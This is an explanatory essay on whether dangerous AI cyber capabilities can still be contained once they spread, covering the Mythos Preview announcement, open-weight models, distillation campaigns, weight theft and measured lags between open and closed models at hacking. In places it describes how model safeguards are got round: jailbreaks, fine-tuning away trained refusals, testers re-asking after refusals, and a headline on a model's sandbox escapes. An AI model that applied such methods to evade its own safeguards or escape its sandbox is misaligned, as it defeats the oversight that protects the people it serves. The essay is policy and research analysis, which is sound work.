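# Dual-Use AI Capability After It Has Spread: Whether It Can Still Be Contained

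## The question, the argument and the terms

An AI capability is dual-use if it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. A model that finds flaws in software can help maintainers repair them or help a criminal break in, and a model that answers questions about viruses can help a vaccine developer or someone who wants a weapon. Diffusion is the spread of such a capability to more models and people over time. AI developers and governments have tried to limit diffusion, mainly by restricting who may use the most capable models. Critics say this comes too late because so many models already have the capability that restricting any one of them changes little.

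### The Mythos announcement of April 2026

The dispute took its present form on 7 April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic did not build this general-purpose model for hacking, and attributes its skill at security work to general progress in coding and reasoning. This suggests that other developers who make their models better at programming may produce similar skill without aiming for it.

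The larger change was in the model's ability to turn a software flaw into an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to make a system do what it should not. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, had already repaired. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times in a rerun of the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also set Mythos Preview to work overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning.

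Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. The company called the arrangement Project Glasswing and intended it to let defenders secure the most important systems before comparable models became widely available. A follow-up in May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), gave the model's ability to develop exploits as one of the main reasons for the limited rollout.

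Objections came within days. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (Fort) reported that small models that anyone can download recognised several of the showcased flaws once Fort's team had picked out the relevant code. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, who thought it naive to assume that others could not get similar results already or very soon. The security writer Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie saw no reason to believe Mythos was unique. They also pointed out, in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, that Anthropic had not published how often the model reported flaws that did not exist, so outsiders could not tell whether the showcased finds were typical.

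Both sides had a stake in the argument. Fort's company, AISLE, builds its own system for finding flaws, which runs on models from several developers. A month later, Schneier wrote in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, on Schneier on Security, that Mythos was very expensive to run and that Anthropic did not appear to have the resources for a general release anyway.

Outside assessments put the model somewhere between the two accounts. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called it a step up in a field that was already improving fast. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. On about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit-building, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend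 since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Its advance in finding flaws was unclear, because Glasswing also brought a surge of spending on finding them. On that reading, Fort and Anthropic could both be largely right, since the ability to recognise a flaw had spread further than the ability to exploit it.

### Weights, open and closed models, and safeguards

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, and their final values hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the file and powerful enough computers can run the model, copy it and train it further.

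The developer of a closed model keeps the model's weights to itself. Customers use the model through an interface the developer controls, so the developer can see their requests, refuse some, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and users can then customise the model to their needs, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains. Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models, including the GLM and Kimi families. "Open" refers only to the weights, so the developer of an open-weight model can still keep its training data and methods secret.

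Safeguards are measures against misuse. A model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests is stored in its weights, while filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring and account bans are part of the service the developer runs. A person who downloads an open-weight model therefore decides whether to use any filters, and the developer has no account to ban. Only the trained refusal remains, and users can attack it with further training or with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules.

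Defenders sometimes want this freedom. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating a break-in to its own systems when the safeguards on closed models blocked its forensic requests. According to the policy organisation Aspen Digital, it finished the work on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The dispute is about open-weight models with dangerous capabilities. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) calls open-weight models without such capabilities a public good and denies that his company ever advocated a ban on open weights.

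### The argument, premise by premise

Stated in full, the case that containment has failed runs as follows.

1. Dangerous capability exists in many models that no developer controls.
2. Nobody can withdraw it.
3. Having it is enough, or nearly enough, to cause grave harm.
4. Therefore controlling models no longer prevents that harm.

Aspen Digital makes a cautious version of this case for cyber, arguing that restricting access to the best models may reduce risk less and less as open-weight models catch up. Anthropic has used a similar argument. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over a reported jailbreak. After the department lifted the restriction, Anthropic published tests of the same jailbreak on other, less capable models, and the results implied that the ban had achieved little. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's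 open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, observes that other technology companies made the same case in a July open letter supporting open-weight models, and that Anthropic did not sign it.

Premise 1 depends on open-weight models. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, says that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 has crossed the threshold Mythos Preview set in April, though he adds that he is not a cyber expert. But open-weight models may still trail the best closed ones at hacking. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 did when they jointly evaluated it after its release in July. The capability lag is the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. Mozilla estimated in September that the lag in general ability had shrunk to just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest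 problem*, but the lag in hacking may be different.

Premise 2 is hard to dispute for published weights, since nobody can recall every copy of a file. It fails for capability that exists only in closed models, which a developer or government can still restrict or switch off.

The argument depends most on premise 3, which has the least support. An attacker needs a whole execution path, the sequence of steps, tools and resources that turns a capability into harm, and a model supplies only part of it. In cyber the path includes initial access, a first foothold in the target's network, which an attacker may gain through a stolen password as easily as through an unpatched flaw. Lambert gives the example of a Firefox exploit that works only on people who visit a website the attacker has prepared, so an attacker who has found the exploit must still bring victims to the site. The AI Security Institute's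 tests also suggest that a model alone may not be enough, since Mythos Preview could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. That result is for one model working alone in April, though, and a skilled attacker who uses a model as an assistant may get further.

All of this evidence concerns cyber capabilities. Each premise needs separate evidence for biology, because we can infer little from a model's hacking skill about how much it could help a biological weapons project, and such a project also requires materials, equipment and laboratory work that cannot be downloaded. In both fields, the quantity to measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the other means they have.

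Even if all three premises hold, a control that cannot prevent a harm may still make it rarer. Nolan quotes Eriksen against the idea that Mythos is unique, but Eriksen also says that matching it with smaller models takes more technical skill, careful prompting and better tooling. Much of that tooling is the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, divides the work and checks the results. A model that does well without an elaborate scaffold lets more people carry out the same attack. Its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible, can therefore be considerable even when experts gain nothing from it.

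### Three meanings of containment

People use the word "containment" for three different aims. Preventing spread means keeping a capability from ever reaching people outside a chosen group. Delaying spread means making it reach them later than it otherwise would. Limiting harm means accepting that attackers have the capability and reducing how many of their attacks succeed or how much damage the successful ones do.

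The numbered argument is an objection to prevention. If thousands of people have downloaded weights that contain a capability, nobody can stop it from spreading, and restricting another model later will not change that. Project Glasswing, however, aimed only to delay the spread. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". If comparable models have since appeared, that confirms Anthropic's forecast but does not show that the delay was useless. Showing that would require examining the adaptation buffer, the period between a capability's first appearance in a few models and its wide availability, to see how long it lasted and what defenders did with it.

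Defenders can limit harm without controlling any model. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 flaws in Firefox and then fixed them, and Schneier on Security notes that attackers can no longer use those flaws. It also concedes that many systems cannot be patched and that many others never are. That is a serious weakness, but better maintenance can reduce it whether or not the models have spread. Aspen Digital doubts that restrictions will keep working, so it concludes that the US government should give AI tools and guidance to those who defend critical infrastructure.

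A stronger version of the argument also challenges the claim that restriction can delay the spread of a capability. If the capability was already widely available when a developer restricted it, the restriction gained no time. Fort makes this argument about finding flaws, based on a test of small models. Even if Fort is right, restricting a model can still delay the spread of whatever it does better than other models, which for Mythos Preview was building exploits.

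### Exploits and capabilities, fixed levels and moving frontiers

A published exploit is different from a model that writes exploits, though comparisons with earlier leaks often treat them as the same sort of thing. In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that observers widely attributed to the US National Security Agency. Attackers later used some of the leaked code in WannaCry, and NotPetya relied on an exploit with links to the same agency. Nolan counts both among the most damaging attacks in recent history. The leaked material was specific information, tied to particular flaws. Once the vendor repairs a flaw and users install the repair, the exploit stops working on their machines.

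A model that can write exploits does not depend on any one flaw, so when defenders fix one, an attacker can set the model to look for another. Fixes can even help attackers for a while. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview build exploits from the public record of flaws that vendors had already fixed, work that used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks per flaw. Anyone who has not yet installed the fix is exposed to such an exploit.

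Still, a capability that stays at one level becomes less dangerous as defenders use it too. They can run the same model over their own code and, in time, fix much of what it finds. The maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily audited code libraries, had reportedly used several AI scanners before Glasswing. Epoch AI reports that when Mythos Preview then examined the code, it found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl shows what is possible, but it isn't typical, because most software has had far less scrutiny and new code brings new flaws.

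The frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time, keeps advancing. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, and that 588 of these were previously unknown. Five days later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which it said was better at finding flaws than its predecessor (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

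So a claim that "the capability" has spread must specify a capability level and a date. Lambert's judgement about GLM-5.3 concerns the level of April 2026. If he is right, nobody can any longer prevent the spread of what Mythos Preview could do. The argument will apply to the level of GPT-6 Cyber, which a developer still controls, only when anyone can download a model that matches it.

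## How a capability spreads from one model to many

OpenAI still controls GPT-6 Cyber, but others can gain a similar capability by several routes. Another developer may build a comparable model, using its own methods or training on the first model's answers, and then publish the weights. Someone may steal a model's weights. Training a model to a given standard also gets cheaper every year, and users learn to get more out of the models they already have. Some of these routes take years and others take a day, and a measure that slows one may not affect another.

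### Cheaper training

Training a large model takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how capabilities spread as training gets cheaper. It models performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where f_h converts an investment of i dollars into computing operations and f_a converts those operations into performance p, a directly measurable quantity such as how accurately a model predicts text. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. With such improvements, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

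Improvements in training efficiency have two effects. The access effect is that training a model with a given capability gets cheaper, so more people can afford to do it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. Suppose that models become able to write exploits once their performance passes a certain threshold. The company with the largest budget trains such a model first. A mid-sized company does so later, when efficiency has improved further, and a small research group later still. By then, the same improvements have given the leading company a stronger model, which may have new capabilities of its own.

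Large investors therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Pilz and colleagues think these investors' lead is wider than this simple picture implies, because the largest companies have raised their spending faster than everyone else and keep their best algorithms secret. The lead shrinks when performance nears a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra spending can improve them only slightly.

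The developers that spend the most usually reach a new capability first, but biology offers an exception. An early version of AlphaFold, a specialised model that predicts protein shapes, took about a thousandth as much compute as GPT-3, a language model from the same year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in rented compute, and a small laboratory could afford a thousandth of that.

### How long the price takes to fall

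A short calculation gives a sense of the waiting time. Let C be what the first developer paid for training, B the budget of a later actor, and g the factor by which the cost of the same capability falls each year. After T years the cost is C/g^T. The later actor can afford it once this has fallen to B, which gives:

T = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

Take a model that cost C = $1 billion. The table shows the wait in years for three budgets.

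| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | B = $10 million | B = $100 million | B = $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The value of 3, which covers only better algorithms, appears in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which takes it from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. The same paper puts the gain from cheaper hardware at a factor of about 1.3 a year. Multiplying the two gives 3.9, which shortens the wait for an actor with $10 million from 4.2 years to 3.4. The value of 6 comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models that took different tests on a common scale of capability. As a check, the paper also directly compares earlier models with later ones that matched them using less compute, and the results varied very widely. The value of 60 is best read as an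 extreme case.

A single value of g also hides how efficiency gains vary with training budget and over time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern training methods with an older type of language model. In very small training runs, all the innovations tested improved efficiency about 8-fold in combination. When the results are extrapolated to 2023 budgets, one of those innovations alone, the switch to the transformer design that today's language models use, improves efficiency 352-fold. An actor with a small budget may therefore gain less from an innovation than the leader does. Progress may also come in a few large jumps, in which case a smooth yearly rate would poorly predict progress over any particular two or three years.

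Even so, the calculation shows that small groups training their own models cheaply cannot account for most of the recent spread. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months, according to an AI Security Institute estimate reported in NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. An actor with $10 million would need over a year even at g = 60. At the more usual values of 3 and 6, that lag fits an actor who spends roughly half of what the leader spent. Well-funded developers that train close to the frontier and then publish the result can account for the spread, especially if they save some of the cost by learning from the leader's model.

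### Independent development and published weights

Several companies can quickly develop the same capability independently because they work on the same problems with similar methods and budgets. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports that soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as good at finding flaws and writing exploits. That supports the critics who doubted Mythos was unique. But OpenAI's model was closed too, so the capability had spread to a second company without reaching the public.

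Each additional developer still weakens containment because it decides for itself whom to serve and whether to publish. Secrecy somewhat slows the spread to new developers. Pilz and colleagues observe that leading developers now publish few details of their methods, which spread mainly when employees change jobs, something leaks or another team has the same idea. Limits on computing power can also slow the spread. A voluntary pause could work while only a few developers have the capability, but as costs fall, more companies would have to join.

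Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download a capability that only a few companies had. This can happen in a day, and the people who download the model pay none of its training cost. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its full weights on 27 July. It was the largest open language model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. A model that large will not run on an ordinary computer. Users need expensive hardware or a company to host it, which keeps out casual users but not a criminal group with money.

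The developers that publish such models run industrial-scale projects. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2×10^25 operations. That is less than the largest American runs used, but more than 10^25, a level no model had passed before GPT-4 in 2023.

The Chinese government may slow the release of weights. In October 2026 it proposed requiring licences to export the core technology of large AI models, including their weights. A model would need a licence if it took at least 10^26 operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's leading models. ChinaTalk counts only four Chinese models above the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3, and none above the operations threshold. The draft leaves unclear how far publishing weights for free counts as an export.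 It also exempts technology already public, which gives companies a reason to release their next models before the rules become final.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many prompts to a strong model, the source, collects the answers and trains its own model, the student, to produce similar ones. The developer can also have the source grade the student's answers, or write practice tasks that the student learns from by trial and error. The source's step-by-step reasoning is especially useful training material. Many closed models don't show it, so distillers ask the model to reconstruct the reasoning behind an answer it has already given.

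Distillation is legal, and developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model against its terms of use. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. It does not sell access to its Claude models in China, and it says the three companies used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. It also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If this account is right, a capability can start to spread by distillation on the day a developer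 offers it for sale.

OpenAI and Google made similar complaints in the same month. Google's was about an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. The practice also extends beyond China. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that OpenAI has pointed out Elon Musk's admission in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models. Evidence about China also comes from sources other than American competitors. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which found that distillation from US models had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use.

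### How much the accusations establish

The most prominent accusation concerns Kimi K3. In July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop it. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that AI experts objected to the lack of evidence and argued that a model's outputs are not copyrighted. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, mocked the accusation because it would mean the company had trained a frontier model in 15 days, between Fable 5's public release on 1 July and K3's on 15 July.

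Xian's timeline is a fair objection to the idea that K3 is mainly a copy of Fable, but it doesn't rule it out. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5's export in June, so the model existed before July, and Moonshot could have used its answers to refine a mostly finished K3. Moonshot could also have used outputs from older Claude models. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed K3's responses and found that it called itself Claude in a significant share of them, according to The Insider. That suggests K3's training data contained Claude's outputs, but it doesn't show which Claude model they came from or how much K3 gained from them. Moonshot has credited K3's improvements to architectural changes and denied that they came from distillation.

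The fullest official account is a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models, and describes distillation as the core of how these companies develop AI. The advisory also calls DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. Many people had taken that figure as proof that training a frontier model had become cheap. If the agencies are right, part of the saving came from American developers' spending, and a company without access to those developers' models could not repeat it.

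The advisory has weaknesses, though. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. GPT-5 could have contributed to later versions of DeepSeek's models but not to the original R1. The agencies also do not publish the data needed to calculate how much distillation improved a given model. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the agencies claim only that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, not that it directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

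There is good evidence that Chinese developers collected American models' outputs on a large scale. Several companies detected the collection separately, and Chinese documents describe the practice openly. There is much less evidence that the developers' models depend on these outputs, and that claim comes mainly from parties with an interest in the answer. Anthropic, for example, competes with these developers and uses the collection campaigns as an argument for the export controls it already favoured.

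### Slowing distillation

A developer that sells access to its model cannot stop distillation completely, because each prompt may look harmless and a distillation campaign is visible only in the pattern across many prompts. Anthropic looks for highly repetitive requests from coordinated accounts, shares its findings with other companies and checks the identity of some customers more strictly. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic has since stopped users from editing a conversation's history, a technique that can help extract a model's reasoning.

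According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the security agencies go further and advise developers to give suspected distillers less detailed reasoning, or to pass their requests to a weaker model without telling them. The Next Web objects that a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way to know.

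There are signs that such measures work. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Z.AI did not release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 as planned, and that a person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. That explanation comes from one anonymous source, and Z.AI did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, expects the measures to affect mainly the updates between flagship releases. Distilled data is most useful in post-training, the stage that refines a model for particular tasks, whereas a new flagship needs a large initial training run and therefore compute.

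### Whether safeguards limit what imitators learn

A student model can copy only the answers in its training data. If a closed model refuses to help with advanced hacking, or a filter blocks its answer, the distiller can't collect that answer for training. The closed model's safeguards would then limit what its imitators can learn from it as well as what its users can obtain.

K3 did much worse at hacking than its strong general results would suggest. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may be because the government testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards when comparing them with K3, and so measured abilities that a distiller using the public versions would hardly ever see. Anthropic's list of what the three Chinese developers were after is consistent with this explanation, since it includes reasoning, coding and tool use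 but not hacking.

However, this inference rests on one pattern of results, which other causes could also produce. Chinese developers have less compute, which might hurt them most on the hardest tasks. US government testers also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones at hacking since early 2025, well before Fable 5 existed. A more direct test would train two copies of one student model on the same source model, one with the source's filters on and the other with them off, and compare how well the two can hack. The Decoder cites no such experiment.

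Any such protection is likely to be partial, and safeguards may at most delay the spread of the abilities they hide. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview's skill at exploits came from general progress in coding and reasoning, and filters let ordinary coding answers through. A student model that learns to program well from those answers may become good at exploits without ever seeing one. Trial-and-error training on practice tasks can also take it beyond anything the source model has shown. The security agencies say Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by the middle of the year. If Lambert is right that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 has reached the level Mythos Preview had in April, safeguards on American models did not keep Z.AI from getting there.

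A student model does not automatically inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic warned in February that distilled models were unlikely to keep them, and the White House went further in an April memorandum. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), it said that distillation lets foreign companies deliberately remove security measures, but acknowledged that their models do not match the full capabilities of the originals. The testers of Kimi K3 found that it helped with exploits and attacks without objecting. Its developer may not have trained it to refuse, so this does not show that distillation removed any safeguards.

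### Theft of weights

Stealing a model's weights has worse consequences than distilling the model, though officials often describe distillation as theft too. A distiller has to train a new model and gets only a partial imitation, while someone who copies the weights has the whole model, including every ability that filters hid from the public. The thief needs only the hardware to run it, and the trained refusals are the only safeguard left, as with an open-weight model. For a closed model such as GPT-6 Cyber, theft of the weights is the only route that could give an outsider the complete capability at once.

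Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves of model weights, but report no case of theft. In the accusations of 2026, Anthropic, Kratsios and the security agencies all allege that Chinese companies collected outputs, not that they copied weights. A theft could still have gone unreported, because a state that had stolen a model would have every reason to use it in secret. Developers can make theft harder by limiting which employees and machines can reach the weights and by watching for large transfers of data. Theft spreads a capability less than publication does if the thief keeps the file private, because it adds one holder rather than thousands.

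### Getting more out of an existing model

A capability can also spread without any new model. Users can get more out of an existing model by letting it work on a problem for longer, running many attempts and keeping the best, or building a better scaffold. Axios reports that the AI Security Institute saw such gains with Mythos and concluded that extra computation at the time of use can markedly improve a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks on its own. The same should hold for open-weight models. If so, a test on the day such a model is released may understate what people can do with it a year later.

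Scaffolds are also easy to share. The network equipment maker Cisco has published a blueprint for using advanced models in security work. Its researchers found that telling a model to be careful helped less than requiring checkable claims and then having the model verify them. Anyone can apply this lesson to any model, and doing so requires only extra computation.

The price of that computation and the skill needed to direct a model both slow this route. Companies that tried Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber got the best results when experienced researchers guided the work and checked the findings. At the security company Palo Alto Networks, about 30% of the flaws the models reported were false alarms, although the rate fell once the company adapted the model to the systems it was searching. Lee Klarich, the company's chief product officer, doubts that the need for expertise will hold back skilled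 attackers, who already know how to exploit software.

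## How far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking

Testers can estimate how far hacking ability has spread by giving open-weight and closed models the same tasks and comparing their scores and release dates. Estimates from 2026 range from no lag to more than seven months. Nobody can give a figure for the hardest tasks yet because no open-weight model has caught up on them. Much of the disagreement comes from testers measuring different things.

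### Calculating a capability lag

Choose a test and a score s. If t_closed(s) is the release date of the first closed model to reach that score, and t_open(s) is the release date of the first open-weight model to do so, the capability lag at that score is:

L(s) = t_open(s) − t_closed(s)

Testers measure the gap by finding the earliest closed model that did about as well as a new open-weight model. For example, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on a set of short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. GLM-5.2 was therefore four months behind on those tasks.

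The measured lag depends on the task, since a model can be good at finding flaws and poor at exploiting them. It also depends on how reliable the model has to be. Models usually succeed at a task once in ten attempts some time before they succeed in most attempts, and the lag can differ between the two standards. The choice of closed model matters too, because developers sell some models to everyone, reserve others for vetted customers and keep their newest ones in-house. If testers leave out a restricted model that reached the same score earlier, they underestimate the lag.

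Measures of general ability are a poor substitute for tests of hacking. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models in an evaluation that covered mathematics, natural science, software engineering and abstract reasoning as well as cyber. UK AISI put DeepSeek V4-Pro only five months behind on its short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, by contrast, trails further in hacking than in general ability. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), its general ability to work through tasks with tools rivals that of Claude Opus 4.8, yet UK AISI found that its hacking ability matched that of two older models, Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

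In June GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February, but no open-weight model had yet matched Mythos Preview, which was already two months old. Epoch AI points out that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both jumped well above the earlier trend in cyber capability. Earlier lags are therefore an uncertain guide to how long open-weight models will take to match them.

A lag in months can shrink while the gap in ability grows. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that, up to mid-2025, the length of cyber task a model could complete unaided was doubling at least every eight months, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. If it doubles every eight months, a model ten months ahead can handle tasks 2^(10/8), or about 2.4, times as long as the trailing model can. If it doubled every four months, a model only six months ahead could handle tasks 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times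 as long.

### The AI Security Institute's study of July 2026

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* was the institute's first public analysis of the lag. It covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which UK AISI chose because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model at hacking when the model was released.

The study used two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding and exploiting a flaw or working out what a program does without its source code. UK AISI sorted the tasks by the experience a person would need: 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task and could process up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

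The other test was a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether it could break in from outside. UK AISI averaged each model's progress over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

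| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

UK AISI sums this up as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The summary fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which did worse on the range than a closed model released seven months earlier, although that model was not among the best at hacking at the time. The 6-to-10-month figure comes from internal tests that UK AISI has not published in detail, so outsiders cannot easily check how much the lag has narrowed.

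UK AISI treats the range as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. It is also hard to tell why a model stalls on the range. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck, but it may have lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2's four-month lag held at all four difficulty levels, but the result is least certain at the expert level, which matters most for serious attacks, because there are only eight expert tasks.

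UK AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it did not tune its setup to get the most out of them. Refusals hardly affected the results, because V4-Pro declined only a few tasks and the testers got past this by asking again. UK AISI also warns that its findings do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

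### Kimi K3's results

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July, gave an early indication of the gap. A week later, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The assessment rests on a small selection of tests because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what the institutes could run.

One of these tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a complete exploit. The lowest stages involve reaching the faulty code and making the program crash. The highest is arbitrary code execution, where an attacker can run code of their choice on the target. K3 scored 32% overall and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but K3 did not achieve arbitrary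 code execution on any of the 41 flaws. The strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws.

K3 built no full exploits in 41 attempts. If we treat the flaws as a random sample of similar ones, this result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, still far below the strongest models' 49% success rate.

K3 did better on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They add that the range has no active defenders, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms and was deliberately built with a route to the goal.

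The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the comparison does not measure how much help a criminal could get from each model. Someone with an ordinary account on a closed service may get less help with an attack from a stronger model than from K3.

### Kimi K3 against Mythos Preview

How far K3 trailed Mythos Preview depends on the standard used. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, was the first model to complete The Last Ones. K3 came out 100 days later and also completed it. K3 was therefore a little over three months behind when measured by first completion, a shorter lag than UK AISI found for GLM-5.2 on either kind of test.

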